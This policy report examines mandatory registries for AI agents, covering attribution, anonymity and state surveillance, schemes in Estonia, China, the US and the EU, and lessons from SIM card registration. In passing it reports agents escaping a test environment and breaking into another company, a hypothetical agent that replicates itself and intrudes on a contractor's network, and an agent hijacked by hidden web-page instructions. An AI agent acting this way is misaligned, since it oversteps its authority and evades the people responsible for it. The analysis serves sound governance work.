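# Mandatory AI Agent Registries: Accountability, Anonymity and State Surveillance

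## AI agents, accountability and anonymity

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with limited human direction, by taking actions such as buying, sending or changing things. A chatbot that only recommends a flight is not an agent, but software using the same model is one if it can log in to the airline's website and pay for the ticket. The principal is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that can be legally responsible for it. The provider is the company that supplies the agent or the model it runs on.

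An agent registry is a record that links AI agents, or their providers, to identified people or organisations. A mandatory registry would make registration a legal condition of running some or all agents. Its main purpose is to trace a harmful action to the agent that took it, and then to the person or organisation the agent acts for. The main objection is that a government, or anyone who breaks into the registry, could use it to see what ordinary people do through their agents.

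### Why an agent's actions are hard to pin on anyone

Agents cost almost nothing to create. Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, had about 1.5 million of them in early 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the security firm Wiz found that roughly 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz also found that the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script.

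AI agents also lack anything like a body. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that they can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish. In its hypothetical example, a household agent offers to speed up the internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and the logs include an agent that nobody will claim. The example illustrates why even a careful person would rather their agent were hard to trace, since anyone who runs an agent risks liability for it.

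Agents also move between services. A login or access key identifies a customer to one shop or airline, but as Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) observe in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, it cannot link the customer's agent to what it did elsewhere or to the helper agents it started along the way. Network addresses cannot do this reliably either, because they change and several people may share one. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which tell agents apart within one domain, from global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet. Most of the identifiers that services hold today are local.

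Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Owns This Agent?* that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, because they use the same accounts and networks and leave much the same traces. Investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. The paper's concern is that each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and that agents will produce cases faster than investigators can work through them. As a precedent, the paper cites reports of software vulnerabilities, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US standards agency NIST processed a record of nearly 42,000 in 2025, but its backlog still grew. This shows how a manual process can fall behind, but not how many agent harms go untraced.

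### Two links and one fraudulent purchase

Suppose an agent orders a €1,400 laptop from an online shop with a stolen card number and has it sent to a parcel locker. The cardholder disputes the charge, the bank takes the money back from the shop, and the shop wants to know who did it.

Tracing an AI agent's action to whoever is responsible requires a link from the action to the agent and another from the agent to its principal. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each link must be independently verifiable before a court can join them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, makes nearly the same distinction, between "causal attribution" (which agent caused the outcome) and "principal attribution" (who authorised it).

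Take the link from the order to the agent. The evidence exists, but different parties hold different pieces of it.

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shop | The order, the customer account, the network address, the time | Which agent this was, and which provider served it |
| Provider of the model | The session log and the account behind it | What happened at the shop |
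| Card issuer | The charge and the cardholder's complaint | Anything about the agent |
| Agent registry, if there is one | An identifier and a name | What the agent did |

The shop doesn't know which provider to ask. Even if it did, the provider would have to find one session among the many running at the same time. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. They note that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the break-in was attributed only after the two companies' separate investigations converged.

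A registry is a list of names, so it helps the shop only if something links this particular order to an entry on the list. For that, the agent would have to present a credential, a digitally signed statement that proves its registration, and the shop would have to keep an attribution record, which shows which registered agent made the request.

When several agents contribute to a harm, even good records may not establish who is responsible. Reid and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. The chain of records may have gaps. It may be complete, but the decisive step may still be hard to find. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm resulted from many actions that were each reasonable, in which case an investigator can only name the whole group. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers once agents trigger one another's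 behaviour.

Even if the shop learns which agent placed the order, it may not be able to trace the agent to its principal. The agent may run under a shared account, serve many users without logging who asked for what, or never have been tied to a responsible person. Reid and colleagues say existing technology can close these gaps inside a single company. They see a harder problem on the open internet, where there may be no body with the standing to issue identities to everyone's agents.

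Tracing an agent to a registered name may also identify the wrong person. The name may belong to a straw registrant, a real person whose identity the agent's controller used to register it, or to an honest customer whose agent followed instructions hidden in a web page. He and colleagues concede the first problem, that a trace can reach a definite legal person who is not the responsible one. Even with the right name, courts would have further questions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses the term "legal attribution gap" for the difficulty of establishing for whom an agent acted, whether that person had the authority and legal capacity for the act, and what rights and obligations follow from it. Tracing mostly helps establish for whom the agent acted.

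### Four meanings of accountability

People who call for accountable agents may mean quite different things, and He et al. distinguish four. The first is visibility, which lets operators or the public observe what agents do. The second is reputation, a lasting public track record that others consult before they deal with an agent. The third is prevention, which uses permissions and technical limits to block harmful actions. The fourth is attribution, a reliable way to trace a harmful action to a specific legal person, available only through due process.

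They argue that only attribution carries legal force, because it identifies a defendant. In the laptop case, full visibility would let the shop replay every step of the fraud but still leave it with nobody to sue. Other shops might be warned by the fraudster's ruined reputation, but this shop would not be repaid. Prevention would have served the shop best had it worked, but no filter catches every fraud, and the victims of those it misses need a remedy.

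He and colleagues work for the Chinese state bodies and the company behind a national identity system for agents, so they have an interest in a thesis that suits that system well. The thesis still holds for the actions they apply it to, those with legal consequences, such as fraud, injury and breach of contract. They don't propose to drop the other three, and the shop wouldn't want to either. A filter that stops most frauds may be more useful to it than the name of a person in another country whom it will never take to court.

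These meanings of accountability also depend on one another. Visibility produces the logs that investigators use to link an action to an agent. Reputation can discipline behaviour where a lawsuit would cost more than the loss, but it depends on identity. Reid and colleagues describe a Sybil attack, in which one party registers many agents that vouch for one another. They explain that these fake endorsements lose their value once others can see that one principal is behind them all. Prevention has to cover the cases where no principal can be reached.

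Arbel and colleagues object, more basically, that having a defendant is often not enough. Principals may live abroad, be dead or have no money. Even a solvent principal nearby may have taken every reasonable precaution against something nobody could foresee. They compare holding only principals liable to a legal system that could punish Walmart, but never the employee, when an employee goes on a murderous rampage. They propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AI agents, with its own assets that a court could seize. Yet they also call tying each action to a human principal, which they name "thin" identity, a necessary first step. Both camps treat attribution as indispensable but disagree about whether it is sufficient.

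The "responsibility gap" is an older worry that when a system learns its own behaviour, nobody may be at fault for what it does. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified audits of agent incidents, follows earlier work that splits this gap into four: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. It addresses only culpability and public accountability, because those are the two gaps that better evidence can narrow. A registry is in much the same position, because it can show a court whom to question but can't make that person blameworthy.

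### Hidden from whom?

People in this debate tend to confuse anonymity, pseudonymity and confidentiality. An act is anonymous, strictly speaking, if nobody holds a record connecting it to the person who did it. It is pseudonymous if it carries a label that stands for the person without naming them. The person's identity is confidential if somebody holds the name and has a duty to keep it from others.

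The distinction matters in practice because most proposals for "anonymous" agents aren't strictly anonymous. In the Chinese design that He and colleagues describe, shops and platforms don't learn who is behind an agent, but a legal authority can find out by compelling two government agencies to cooperate. They call this conditional anonymity and state the condition openly. In stricter terms, the agent is pseudonymous to businesses, and the state holds the name in escrow, which means it stores the name as a third party and may release it only under set conditions.

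Such designs are possible because binding an identity to an agent is separate from disclosing it. Chan and colleagues define identity binding as authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. Neither step requires anyone to publish the name. A registry can therefore hold everybody's name and show it to nobody, or only to some people, so the useful question is who can see the names.

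A user selling a used bicycle through a marketplace has little need for the legal name behind the buyer's agent. The service itself may need to know that a responsible person exists, but not which one. If an agent's identifier is the same everywhere, companies, including providers and advertisers, can pool their records and follow a customer from shop to shop without knowing the customer's name. The usual defence is a pairwise pseudonym, an identifier that differs for each service, so that services cannot use it to match their records. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop about infrastructure for agents, compare it to a licence plate, from which a passer-by learns very little but which the registry can trace to its owner when there is cause.

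The comparison also shows the limits of this protection, since a licence plate hides a driver's identity from other drivers but was never meant to hide it from the police. Pairwise pseudonyms likewise stop shops from matching their records but offer no protection against whoever holds the register, which in a mandatory scheme may be the state or a body that the state can compel. He and colleagues think the choice between designs should depend on whether the private sector or the government is the greater threat in a given country. That is a fair test, although the people living under the greater threat may have little say in the answer.

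### Where agent identifiers came from

Three papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI developed the idea of an identifier for agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., January 2024) proposed identifiers alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. It left open which of an agent's outputs should carry the identifier, who should be able to see it, and whether it should point to a particular agent or only show that some agent was involved. It gave purchases as one example of an action that might warrant an identifier. A regulator that received reports of an agent running financial scams could look up the identifier and ask the provider to investigate or shut the agent down.

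The same paper raised the surveillance objection in nearly its present form. If agents take over much of what people do, information about agents is close to information about their users. It may even be easier to collect, because it all passes through the provider. Governments or providers could abuse this access. The paper also warned that if useful services turned away agents without approved identifiers, users would feel pressure to choose agents from certified providers, whatever those providers logged. It suggested voluntary standards as one solution but acknowledged that they might not deter malicious users, which is much of the case for a mandatory registry.

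By June, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) had made the proposal more exact by attaching the identifier to an instance, which is roughly one user's session with a system. The ID works much like a tail number, which identifies one aircraft rather than a model of aircraft. This matters because two instances of the same system can behave differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one. An ID could also link a "descendant" instance to the "ancestor" that created it, so that many helper instances would be traceable to one starting point. However, even regenerating a reply in a chat creates a new instance under this definition, so a registry with a separate entry for each would be enormous.

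They listed three attacks that an ID must withstand: altering it in transit, forging one in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine one to the wrong instance. They also proposed selective disclosure, under which a user's verified identity might be visible only to government authorities, and warned that a data breach or legal investigation could expose it further. They recommended only limited experiments, chiefly where agents make financial transactions or contact real people, and thought that instances without IDs should still have access to services. Universal registration, which would cover every agent whatever it does, goes well beyond that.

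The 2025 paper on infrastructure divided the idea into identity binding, which ties an agent to a legal person; certification, which provides assurance about the agent's properties; and an agent ID, which brings the results together. For cases where the person's name should stay hidden, Chan and colleagues suggested a trusted intermediary that would reveal it when needed, as internet providers do with subscriber details in criminal investigations. They also warned that less anonymity, or even the threat of it, could expose people to doxxing (the hostile publication of private details), discourage whistleblowers and make people slower to voice new ideas. Leaked ID logs could show attackers which agents are worth hijacking and which websites to set traps on. They concluded that identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

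By August 2026, the workshop that Gillian Hadfield and colleagues describe had turned much of this into a concrete architecture, with third-party registries, pairwise pseudonyms, and checks that grow stricter as a transaction becomes riskier. They wrote that it could begin without new legislation. Hadfield was also a senior author of the 2025 paper, which had left open who should be able to ask an intermediary for a name, and under what conditions. Legislators who make registration compulsory must settle that, but first they must decide which links between actions, agents and principals have to exist and who has to be able to see them.

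## Which agents must register and what the register records

A law to register AI agents must specify what has to be registered, what triggers the duty to register, what information the register holds, who can read it, and what happens to agents that are not registered. In 2026 Estonia and China published plans that involve registering agents, and a US senator introduced a bill to register agent providers. The European Union had already provided for a public database of high-risk AI systems. These schemes differ so much that calling them all registries can mislead.

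### Five design choices

A register can list models, providers, agents or running copies of agents. In the earlier example of the laptop ordered with a stolen card, a list of models would show the shop only that the agent ran on a model many other customers also use. A list of providers would identify the company to ask, but that company would still have to search its logs for the session and the account behind it. A list of agents and their principals would already link the agent to a person. A list of running copies could distinguish the copy that placed the order from the others, but one evening's use might create dozens of entries.

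The more finely a register divides its entries, the more it reveals about ordinary people. A list of providers identifies only companies, while a list of agents identifies those companies' customers. A list of running copies comes close to recording when each customer used an agent and for how long.

Universal registration applies to anyone who runs an agent. Limited registration covers only some providers, uses or transactions. It might apply to a sector such as medicine, an act such as making a payment, or a connection to a particular kind of service. Someone whose agent only sorts holiday photographs would appear on a universal register but not on one for payments.

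The shortest useful register entry is an identifier and a name. A longer one might add the model, the agent's permissions, a spending limit or a safety certificate. A log of what the agent does is a different kind of record that reveals far more, and it need not be in the register. The provider or the shop can keep it, as they mostly do now.

Different users need different parts of an entry. A shop may only need to know whether an agent has a valid registration, while a court needs the registrant's name. A public register suits companies much better than private individuals, because companies publish their addresses anyway.

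A government can fine people who don't register their agents, order services to block those agents, let services refuse them, or do nothing. A law that requires registration but has no consequence for ignoring it may have less effect than a voluntary scheme that every bank requires agents to join.

### Estonia's optional code

Estonians use a state-issued digital identity to log in to public services and sign documents. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved an advisory council's proposal to extend the idea to AI agents through what he called an AI personal identification code. The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* describes agents that would act for people, companies or organisations within limits that others could verify and audit.

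The government's main argument was that a separate identity would let users limit an agent's permissions. Without one, people who want an assistant to deal with an official system may have to give it access to all their rights, services and data. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reports that a user could instead allow the agent only to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or spend up to a set amount. *Estonia creates AI 'ID Codes' to govern autonomous agents* (Desmarais, 2026) reports the same rationale. Michal also wanted it to be clear who is ultimately responsible for what an agent does, which is the argument for tracing. Limiting permissions requires a record of what the agent may do, such as a spending limit, to protect the person who lends it their authority, while tracing requires a name on file to protect whoever deals with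 the agent.

By October the government had narrowed the plan. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR, describes a draft under which only individuals could register at first, with one agent each. The government would see how that worked before going further. Each code would link to a person and be stored in a shared register, where authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting.

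A limit of one agent per person is tight, given that the people behind Moltbook's agents had an average of 88 each. Someone with one agent for email and another for shopping would have to leave one off the register or, if the rules allow it, run both under the same code. The register could then link an agent to its principal, but a shared code wouldn't show which agent had acted.

By the deadline for comments, no ministry had approved the draft, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that had. Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of criticism calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared. The company thought the draft could be dangerous if adopted as written, and advised ministries not to approve it.

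Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, told ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would have to authenticate itself and sign documents about as securely as a person does with the national ID card or its mobile equivalents. Giving broad authority to agents with weaker protection could make the whole system less secure. This objection applies to any agent registry. Unless agents have to prove that they are entitled to use their codes, a thief could quote somebody else's code and the register would lead investigators to the victim.

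Liina Vahtras, the economy and industry minister, said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but would not give agents their own identities. This is a more modest purpose than the "official digital identities" Michal had spoken of in June, and it doesn't answer Ansper's objection, because a mark that separates people from their agents is useful only if others can't easily copy it. Vahtras also noted that people already give agents their card details to buy flights, and treated this as a reason for the state to intervene. The risk is real, but a code in a register does not by itself protect the card details.

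Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026. It would amend the Public Information Act and let people register a unique agent code (Teige, 2026, *Estonia's Code for AI*). The stated purpose is to show whether a person or their agent performed an action and to keep the agent's actions safe, controllable and linked to a specific person (the business newspaper Деловые ведомости, 2026, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*). Supporters called the plan a bold step, while critics called it a PR trick. The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, must pass the bill before it can become law.

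Registration in Estonia's agent registry would be voluntary, at least in law, because the bill lets people have a code but does not require one.

### China's filings and its planned platform

On 8 May 2026 China's Cyberspace Administration, its National Development and Reform Commission and its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology jointly issued Implementation Opinions on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides an English translation. China has not ordered every agent onto a state register, though readers could conclude that it has if they combine the Opinions' two separate mentions of registration.

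The fourth item of the Opinions covers what the three bodies call the intelligent internet, a network on which agents would find and deal with one another. They propose to "explore the creation of agent registration platforms". Such a platform would manage digital identities, let users search for agents and publish what each agent can do. It would also hold information about developers, deployment methods, interface protocols and compliance certificates. The item sets no deadline and does not require anyone to register.

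The eleventh item of the Opinions comes closer to an obligation. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the cyberspace authorities and relevant regulators are to decide where agents may operate and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls, in line with existing laws and standards. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

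Only filing is therefore compulsory, and only for some agents. Even for those agents, the Opinions are instructions to regulators, so a company making a medical agent would check its sector's rules to learn what it must file and when. Geopolitechs expects the strictest treatment for agents that diagnose patients, control financial risk, or approve applications to the government, and lighter treatment for a general office assistant. An agent that buys laptops doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it isn't for office work or entertainment, and retail may not count as a sensitive sector.

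A filing also differs from the kind of agent registry entry needed for tracing. A company files information about a product, so the regulator knows who makes the diagnostic agent and how it performed in tests. The regulator does not necessarily know which hospital used it on a given day, and is even less likely to know who used a consumer agent to order something. How intrusive the "information reporting" for low-risk uses would be depends on who must report what to whom, which the Opinions do not specify.

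The planned platform is harder to judge because its purposes require different information. As a directory, it would help a travel agent, for example, find a hotel's agent and check its certificates. That requires information about developers and capabilities, but not about users. Identity management could require much more. The Opinions call for research into agent identity systems but do not oblige anyone to use the national system that He and colleagues describe, which makes users' names accessible only through two government agencies. If a later rule joined that system to the platform and made both compulsory, China would have something close to universal registration. The May text lays some of the groundwork for this but does not require it.

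### The American bill on providers

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is a pending bill, S. 5051. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced it on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Warner had released a discussion draft on 29 June, and his office invited comments before formal introduction (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Some later accounts still treat the bill as a draft.

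The June draft is mainly about competition. It would require a platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers to let a user's chosen agent manage the user's account, purchases and posts on the same terms as the user. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), the legal scholar Ellen Goodman warns that agents could let platforms control what people do online, and sees truly independent agents as a possible counterweight.

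Under the AI AGENT Act, a provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before its agents used the interfaces that platforms must open to them. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* explains that a malicious app could pose as software that serves the user, as a personality quiz called "This Is Your Digital Life" did when it gathered Facebook data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. An agent could do more damage than a quiz if it had access to someone's messages and shopping account.

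Providers might face little scrutiny before they register. The U.S. Senate draft allows the FTC to accept self-attestation, in which a provider declares that it meets the terms. The FTC, or an independent certification body that it recognises, then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. Unless the FTC's rules delay access until the evaluation ends, a dishonest provider could have almost six months on large platforms before anyone examined it. After that, the FTC could remove it from the register for breaching the duties the bill places on agents, such as protecting users' data, following their directions and not profiting at their expense.

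Senator Mark Warner's office promised "an FTC registry for trusted AI agents" when it announced the bill (*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026), but the draft text would register providers instead. This is more private for most people, because a customer of a large provider would not appear on the FTC's list. An investigator would have to get the customer's name from the provider.

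The draft makes an exception for users who operate an agent on their own behalf, whom it counts as providers. Someone who runs an open model on a home computer, perhaps because they don't want a company to see what they do, would have to register with a federal agency before their agent could use a large platform's interface, while someone who pays a company for an agent would not. The rule makes sense if every agent that enters a platform needs somebody to answer for it, but it would put some of the most privacy-conscious users on a government list and leave almost everybody else off.

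The draft doesn't specify which facts a provider must submit or who may read them, so the FTC would presumably settle both in its rules. Existing federal privacy and surveillance statutes would continue to apply. The register would not include activity logs. Each agent would have to keep real-time records of what it does and show them to its user on request, except any the user has told it to delete. This exception is good for privacy, but a fraudster could tell the agent to delete the record of a purchase as soon as the parcel arrived, leaving only whatever record the platform had kept.

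Warner's section-by-section summary states that only registered agents will be able to access large platforms. The draft text, however, says that a platform "may" refuse an agent whose provider has not registered, so the platform could also admit it. The provider would still break the law by using the interface, and the FTC could seek penalties that count each affected user as a separate violation.

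Some agents would never be asked to register. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and deal with a website as if they were the user. The bill is written for agents that connect through a separate interface. The laptop fraudster's agent could use the shop's ordinary website and enter the stolen card number without being asked to register. The shop might also be far too small to count as a large platform.

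Warner cited the break-in at Hugging Face when presenting the bill, but the agents responsible had escaped from an OpenAI test environment, and no consumer had sent them to manage an account. They would not have fitted the draft's definition of a custodial user agent, the only kind whose provider must register. The incident is therefore only loosely connected to FTC registration, although Davis Wright Tremaine thinks it shows the relevance of that and other parts of the bill. The firm makes a stronger point, it seems, when it criticises the bill for not settling when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when a genuine, authenticated agent does something its user never authorised. Registration could help a court find the provider in such a case, but it would not settle whether the provider should pay.

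### The European database of products

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a product-safety approach. Providers of AI systems for certain high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, will have to register themselves and each system in an EU database before putting it on the market. Each entry includes the provider's name and contact details and a description of the system's purpose. Most of the database will be public, but entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control go into a restricted part that only authorities can read. Providers that fail to register can be fined.

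Here the duty to register depends on a system's purpose, not on whether it is an agent. Software that ranks job applications must be registered even if it never acts on its own, while an agent that could spend all the money in a bank account through careless purchases may not need to be. Public bodies must also register their use of certain high-risk systems, but a private employer's recruitment system appears in the database only as the vendor's product.

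A rejected applicant could therefore look up the system and its maker. The register covers products and not each use of them, so the entry would not show which employer had used the system on which application. This makes the database little help in tracing a particular action, but it also means the database exposes almost nothing about private individuals.

### Companies and licence plates

Arbel and colleagues would register the AI-run companies they propose, which they call A-corps, rather than individual agents. A register of agents would have to track every copy that the household agent in their example made of itself. If the register listed companies instead, all the copies acting for a company could share one entry, and a claimant would sue the company.

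Their case for this is about compensation as well as identity, since a victim could recover losses from the company's own assets. But someone would still have to show that a particular agent was acting for a particular company. A fraudster could also set up an A-corp, keep its account almost empty and abandon it after the first complaint, as people already do with shell companies. To prevent this, the proposal would have to require minimum capital or insurance, and either would raise costs for a hobbyist with a single agent.

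In the approach discussed at the workshop that Hadfield and colleagues reported on, checks would depend on how risky a transaction was. An agent that looks up train times might need to prove nothing, while one that moves a large sum would need a verified person behind it. The participants also compared registration to licence plates, arguing that strangers can deal with each other more readily if somebody can find a car's owner after a crash.

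Grading the checks by risk has a great advantage over universal registration, because it keeps many harmless uses out of the register. But someone has to grade the transactions, and a cautious bank may treat nearly all of them as high-risk, since it loses money to fraud but isn't harmed when a customer loses privacy.

### The schemes side by side

The A-corp is not in this table because it mainly changes what the register records and could be combined with several answers to the other questions. China has two rows because its filings and its planned platform are separate.

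| Scheme | What goes on the register | What triggers registration | Facts on record | Who can read them | What happens to the unregistered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia's bill | A code for a person's agent, at first one per person | The person's own choice | The code and the person behind it | Authorities checking whose agent it is | No legal duty to register |
| China's sector filings | Agents as products | Use in a sensitive sector or key industry | For regulators to decide | For regulators to decide | Depends on the sector's rules |
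| China's planned platform | Agents | Undecided | Developer, capabilities, interfaces, deployment and certificates | People searching the platform; further access undecided | No penalty proposed |
| Warner's bill (June draft) | Providers, including people who run their own agents | Use of a large platform's agent interface | For the FTC to decide | For the FTC to decide, within existing privacy law | Platforms may refuse them and the FTC can seek penalties |
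| EU database | Providers and their high-risk systems | Marketing a system for a listed purpose | Provider's contact details and the system's purpose | The public, apart from the restricted part | Fines |
| Workshop proposal | Agents and their principals | A transaction risky enough to require it | The link from an identifier to its owner | The registry, which can trace the owner for cause | Services decide whether to deal with them |

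No government scheme in the table is universal. Only Estonia's routinely registers the users of agents, and it is also the only one of the three new government efforts that makes registration optional. Where registration is or may become compulsory, as in the EU, in China's sensitive sectors and under Warner's bill, the requirement applies mostly to companies. No government in the table has yet proposed making every user of an agent register, which is what critics of a mandatory registry fear most.

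The schemes' purposes help explain this. Estonia wants people to be able to delegate safely, China wants agents to find and trust one another, Warner wants to open up the platforms, and the EU wants to keep unsafe products off the market. Tracing a fraudulent order to a person is at most a secondary aim of each. A government that made this its main aim would need more detailed entries than most of these schemes contain, and would have to make services record which registered agent made each request.

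### When an optional code stops being optional

A person can lose the choice not to register without any change in the law. Suppose that Estonia's bill passes and a bank is refunding customers whose agents have made unwanted payments. The bank's fraud department starts to insist on a registration code, because without one it has no named person to ask about a payment. Online shops that lose money on disputed orders have the same reason to require the code. Companies that sell agents then build registration into the sign-up process, because customers have little use for a shopping agent that can't pay.

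After that, the few agents without a code look suspicious for lacking one. Services that still accept them attract the fraud that others have turned away, and eventually they ask for the code too. The optional code has then become a condition of using an agent for anything important. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that users could face similar pressure if useful services refused agents without approved identifiers.

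This prediction about how banks and shops would respond to their losses could be wrong. Services that refuse too many agents lose customers, and a bank with better fraud detection might accept agents that its rivals reject. But the public sector may also push towards requiring a code. *Reason Reserve*, a project of Estonia's state information system agency (RIA), studies how a public institution can verify an agent's authority, allow the right actions and keep clear who is responsible. The project is separate from the plan for the code, though the two inform each other. Once a tax office has built such a check, it needs only a small administrative step to require a code from every agent.

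The limit of one agent per person does little harm while the trial is voluntary, but it could shut people out of services that began requiring a code before the trial ended. A user whose bank and tax office both required a code might want a different agent for each, and companies could not register any agents during the first stage.

Warner's bill would create the same pressure more directly. A platform that refused a registered agent on privacy or security grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC, notify the provider and, in the June draft, give it a provisional 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could also appeal. But the draft says a platform "may" refuse an agent solely because its provider is unregistered. A platform's lawyers would find it safest to refuse every unregistered agent, so "may" could have nearly the same effect as the "only" in Warner's summary.

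The workshop's proposal depends on this kind of pressure from the start. If registries can begin without new legislation, banks and platforms must supply the reason to register. This lets them try a scheme in one market and drop it if it fails. But a few companies could also make registration a requirement for everyday life before any parliament has voted on who may access the records.

Supporters of registries can fairly answer that some pressure to register is necessary, because if no shop asks for a code, the shop that sold the laptop will have nothing to trace. People without a code could also still do their own banking. That is a reasonable alternative while agents are a convenience, but much less so for someone who relies on an agent because a disability makes websites hard to use.

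A legislature can limit the pressure to register while keeping the register. It could list the transactions for which a service may require registration, such as payments above a certain amount, and prohibit services from requiring it for any others. It could also require essential services to remain accessible to people who don't use a registered agent. Estonia would find this easiest to do now, while its code is still only proposed in a bill and no bank has started asking for it.

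## Verifying who is behind an agent: lessons from SIM card registration

An agent registry is useful for tracing only if the names in it are right. Governments have already tried, on an enormous scale, to attach real names to SIM cards, the cheap, disposable chips that give mobile phones their numbers. Registration mandates make people prove who they are before a card will work.

Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* counts 157 governments that required some proof of identity for SIM cards in early 2021, including 14 that also demanded biometric data, such as fingerprints. Since then, the Philippines has adopted a mandate and Mexico has reinstated one, so the total is probably a little higher now. Estonia, which is planning codes for AI agents, was one of the few dozen countries with no such rule for SIM cards.

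### From the shop counter to a police query

Someone buying a prepaid SIM shows an identity document in a shop or uploads it through an app. The seller passes the buyer's details to the phone operator, which activates the card and keeps the record. If the police later get a number from a ransom call, they ask the operator whose name is on it. *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016), from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, describes the operator's duty roughly as recording who is responsible for the phone and giving the details to the authorities on request.

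Countries check SIM buyers' identity documents in very different ways. When the GSMA wrote, most accepted any of several documents, and a shop assistant just looked at the one the buyer presented. Australian law-enforcement agencies had complained that people could evade such checks fairly easily, because a shop can't tell whether a document is valid. A stronger system checks the name and number against a national identity register to confirm that they match. Pakistan also compared the buyer's biometric data with its national database. Nigeria collected biometrics in a stand-alone system, which could detect when someone registered twice but could not confirm that the name was real.

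Stricter checks need not be slower. In November 2026 Smart became the first Philippine operator to check SIM registrations against the national ID system. The change cut registration from about three minutes to less than one, according to *Smart is first PH telco to use National ID verification* (Lopez, 2026). Such checks work only where the state already has a register that covers nearly everyone.

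Phone registers also have an advantage that an agent registry lacks. A mobile network has to identify a SIM before it carries a call, so the operator's logs already link the call to the card, and registration only has to link the card to a person. The shop in the laptop case can't link the order to an agent or the agent to a person. So if registration achieves little for phones, it will probably achieve no more for agents, at least until shops can tell which agent placed an order.

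### Mexico's three registers

Mexico has tried to register phone users three times. Legislators created the first register in 2009 to help police fight crimes such as phone extortion. During the three years it lasted, the rate of extortion rose by 40%, according to Cerillion, which sells billing software to phone operators. Cerillion adds that the rules did not guarantee registered details were genuine, and that criminals reportedly used up to 18 SIM cards in their schemes. According to GSMA (2013), quoted by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, Mexico repealed the register because a policy assessment showed that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted.

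The 40% rise in extortion doesn't show whether the register helped or did harm, because extortion might have risen by 60% without it, or by only 20%. If the register did harm, perhaps it was because criminals were hiding behind other people's names. The policy assessment is stronger evidence because it covered investigations as well as the number of crimes, and a register can help the police find criminals even if it deters nobody. Mexico's register apparently neither deterred criminals nor helped the police find them.

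The second register, introduced in April 2021, required biometric data from anyone buying a new SIM. Civil-society groups told Mexico's Supreme Court that this violated privacy and freedom of expression. The court struck the register down in 2022, by a majority of nine votes according to Reforma (2025). It is therefore unknown whether biometric checks would have solved the problem of false names.

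Mexico brought back registration with a set of laws passed in 2025. Global Network Initiative's *La ampliacion de la vigilancia estatal* likens the new register to the one the court had annulled, and notes that the same laws make operators keep data about people's communications for two years and give their locations to the authorities. Mexico Business News' *CRT Issues Rules for Linking Mobile Lines to CURP, Photo ID* (2026) explains that under rules from the telecommunications regulator (CRT), in effect since 9 January 2026, every line must belong to an identified person or company, and the operators hold the information. The CURP is Mexico's population registry code.

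The CRT had planned to suspend all unlinked lines from 1 July 2026, but then switched to a series of deadlines based on the last digit of the phone number. About 2.5 million lines lost service in August, according to Calibre800's *Suspenden alrededor de 2.5 millones de líneas móviles* (2026). In early September the deadline passed for the 11.4 million numbers ending in 1, and Expansión's *Registro telefónico* (2026) reports that 1.9 million of them, one in six, lost service. By early November 424,429 suspended lines were working again, according to the regulator's count in El Imparcial's *La CRT reporta que 9.4 millones de líneas telefónicas terminadas en 5* (2026).

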